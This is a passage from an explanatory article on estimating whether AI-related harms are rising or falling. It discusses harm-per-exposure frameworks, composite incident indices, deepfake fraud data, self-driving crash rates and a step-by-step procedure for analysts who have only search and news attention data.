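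The ratings also come from conversations that OpenAI described as challenging, so 60 percent is probably too high for ordinary ones. The ratings start with GPT-4o, which was not available in early 2024, so Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that earlier models behaved the same way.

The AIID entries hardly affect the result. The framework uses them as a minimum, since there can't be less harm than the database has already recorded, but a minimum of 2 or 12 makes no difference to an estimate in the millions. Counting the people mentioned in each entry would have been worse. When a language model did this, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two entries that described a general problem instead of a single case. This method therefore corrects attention data by replacing them, though they still add context.

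### What the 58.6 percent means

Mengesha and colleagues weight their classification at 58.6 percent "Mitigating", 31.6 percent "Unclassifiable" and 9.8 percent "Escalating". To get these figures, they assumed that the true amount of harm could be as low as half or as high as twice their estimate, and that the true exposure could be lower or higher by a factor of 1.5. A computer then drew many random values within these margins and checked each time whether harm per conversation had gone up or down.

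With these inputs, harm per conversation clearly falls in about 82 percent of draws and clearly rises in about 14 percent. Because the direction differs between draws, the framework then moves some weight to "Unclassifiable". The 58.6 percent is therefore a cautious score, not the probability that chatbots became safer.

The score also depends on margins that the researchers call rough estimates. The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated one from the other. If the estimated number of users is too high, both estimates are too high and the error cancels, but the simulation treats it as two separate errors and so overstates the uncertainty. But no margin accounts for the possibility that OpenAI graded its models too leniently.

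The same method gives a firmer answer for self-driving cars, which have better records. Mengesha and colleagues used federal crash reports, which rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, and estimated that miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4, and "Mitigating" received a weight of 91 percent. The looser reporting rules of June 2025 may explain part of the fall, but more than 700 reports would have to be missing to explain all of it. The mileage estimate is less reliable than the crash count because the 2025 figure relies on milestones that Waymo announced and a guess at its share of the industry.

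### Why deepfake scams were unclassifiable

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify deepfake investment scams in the US. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints about investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but it did not count those mentioning AI until 2025, when there were about 4,400, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The rise of about half in all investment fraud complaints would be a fair measure of growth in deepfake scams only if AI's share of the fraud had stayed the same.

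Exposure was even harder to estimate. The ideal measure is the number of times scammers tried to deceive someone with a deepfake, but nobody records failed attempts. Security companies report increases ranging from fourfold to 1,300 percent, for different kinds of attack over different periods. The alternative is to count everyone scammers could reach, but the number of American adults who use the internet, about 249 million, has barely changed.

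The answer depends on which measure the analyst picks. If harm rose by half while exposure stayed flat and attempts rose fourfold, each person's risk rose by half, but the chance that an attempt succeeds fell by more than 60 percent (1.5 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.38). Mengesha and colleagues thought it more likely than not that attempts had grown faster than losses, but considered the evidence too weak for a classification.

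That caution is one of the framework's strengths. The deepfake regression always produces a number, however poor its measure of exposure, but under this framework the analyst abstains if experts can't agree or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. For trends based on incident databases, the analyst abstains if either period has fewer than three full matches. By that rule, the AIID's rise from 2 to 12 self-harm entries isn't enough to establish a trend.

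### Composite indices

Another option is to combine many imperfect measures and hope that their errors cancel. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works at a company that insures AI, does this for generative AI from 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages four series, after setting each to 1 in its first year where possible:

- incidents in the AIID that involve generative AI;
- OpenAI's figures on user notices, content moderation and reports of child abuse material;
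- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports of child abuse material;
- lawsuits about generative AI, of which there were 173 over the three years.

A usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that AI models process, and companies' spending on access to the models. Spending counts double. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to 19.6 percent of the 2023 level.

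When the researchers left out one series at a time, the ratio still fell, to between 11.2 and 30.9 percent. When they left out two at a time, it fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception leaves out both the AIID and the lawsuits, keeping only the companies' own figures, and its incident index rises to 145.8. The researchers attribute this mainly to gaps in the 2023 data. The gaps seem to affect the other results too, because leaving out the AIID raises the incident index from 3.77 to 5.94, but if four positive numbers average 3.77, no three of them can average more than 5.03.

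Even so, the size of the apparent improvement seems to depend heavily on the choice of series. AIID incidents roughly doubled over two years while companies' spending on AI grew 25-fold, so the ratio of incidents to spending dropped to 8.7 percent of its starting value. The only comparison within a single company covers one year, from 2024 to 2025. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by just 12.5 percent.

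The researchers acknowledge other biases besides the effects of fashion and routine on the AIID. Companies that spend more on detection find more violations, and their figures mix harms that happened with harms they prevented. Lawsuits depend on what lawyers think they can win. The amount of processed text exaggerates the growth in use, because newer models can process far more text to answer the same question. Spending may understate that growth, because a given level of performance has become cheaper.

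A single decision about which data to include can greatly change such an index. In 2024, OpenAI removed a large number of shared chat links after a policy change, and these removals made up more than 80 percent of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. The researchers excluded them. Otherwise, OpenAI's series would have shown far more incidents in 2024, for a reason unrelated to harm.

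Averaging cancels errors only when they are independent. If boredom halves news coverage, database submissions and searches at the same time, their average halves too. Novelty decay is this kind of shared error, so adding more attention signals to an index does not remove it. A drop in reporting could explain the whole result only if the chance of recording an incident fell by about 80 percent in two years. A smaller drop could still account for part of it, but three annual values are too few to tell how much.

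### A procedure for an analyst who has only attention data

All four methods need data besides attention, such as official counts, a measure of exposure or a company's own figures. Many analysts have only a search chart and a news archive. Epidemiologists have faced the same problem in countries that do not count cases of a disease.

Wang, Guerra and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Monitoring of Infectious Disease Outbreaks with a Combination of Google Trends*, studied RSV, a virus that puts many infants in hospital. They first tested their method where official data existed. They defined the start of an outbreak as the point when searches rose above a threshold calculated from the highest values in the quiet weeks before earlier outbreaks. In Japan and Germany, searches and official cases gave the same average starting week and length for an outbreak.

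They then applied the method to 14 countries without official counts. To judge whether to trust the results there, they calculated the share of all searches that fell within the outbreak weeks. A low share means that searches are spread over the whole year and probably do not follow the disease. Seven of the 14 countries had no clear seasonal pattern. In some, one huge peak made all the other values look tiny on Google's scale, and leaving out 2020 and 2021 when fitting the model improved the results for four countries. Nothing they tried worked for Italy or the Philippines.

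AI harms have no season, so this particular check does not carry over. But an analyst can follow the same order, testing a method where the answer is known and looking for signs of failure where it isn't:

1. Write down the claim before looking at the chart, including the harm, the place, the period and the unit. "Deepfakes are getting worse" could refer to victims, videos or money. Decide also whether the claim is about a sudden jump, a direction or a level. Attention data alone can't establish a level, so for that kind of claim the analyst can stop here.

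2. Check that the signal is more than noise. Download the same search series on several days, always for the whole period at once. If the copies disagree about the direction, or if most of the values are zero, abstain.

3. To allow for changes in how people search, compare the signal with one for a familiar, similar subject, such as ordinary phone scams for voice-cloning scams. Do the same with news, using shares as well as raw counts.

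4. To detect sudden jumps, set a threshold from the quiet weeks of the past year. When the signal crosses it, read the stories that people were reading that week. Count the alarm only if they describe new cases, and ignore it if they are about a film, a new law or somebody's annual report.

5. To judge a trend, work out how far attention per case would have to change to reverse the conclusion. If N, the attention unrelated to new harm, is small, then

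   change in harm = change in signal ÷ change in attention per case

Suppose searches have fallen by 40 percent and attention per case could have fallen by between 0 and 70 percent. Harm is then between 0.6 (0.6 ÷ 1) and 2 (0.6 ÷ 0.3) times its earlier level, so it could have fallen or risen.

6. Narrow that range with a sample. Take perhaps 20 cases of similar severity from each year, from court records or police statements instead of the news, and count the articles about each. This gives a direct, if rough, estimate of how coverage per case has changed. It says nothing about searches, which can fade at a different rate.

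7. If the range still includes both a rise and a fall in harm, abstain, and report the result as a finding about public interest.

An analyst who can't draw a sample for the sixth step can take a rough range for attention per case from the flu data. Within about three years, Google's flu estimate per unit of recorded illness rose 3.6-fold, while Wikipedia views per doctor's visit fell to 0.44 of their earlier level. If attention per case of an AI harm can drift that far, a signal has to grow more than 3.6-fold before the analyst can conclude that the harm has risen, and fall below 0.44 of its starting value before the analyst can conclude that the harm has fallen. These limits come from one disease and two different signals, and attention to a subject as new as AI could easily drift further.

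By this standard, the South Korean search index for "deepfake" cannot be used to track the trend in harm. Its monthly average stayed between 47 and 78 from April 2018 to August 2024, so no month was more than 1.7 times as high as another. An analyst using only this index could report that interest in deepfakes had lasted for six years, but not whether the number of victims had risen or fallen.
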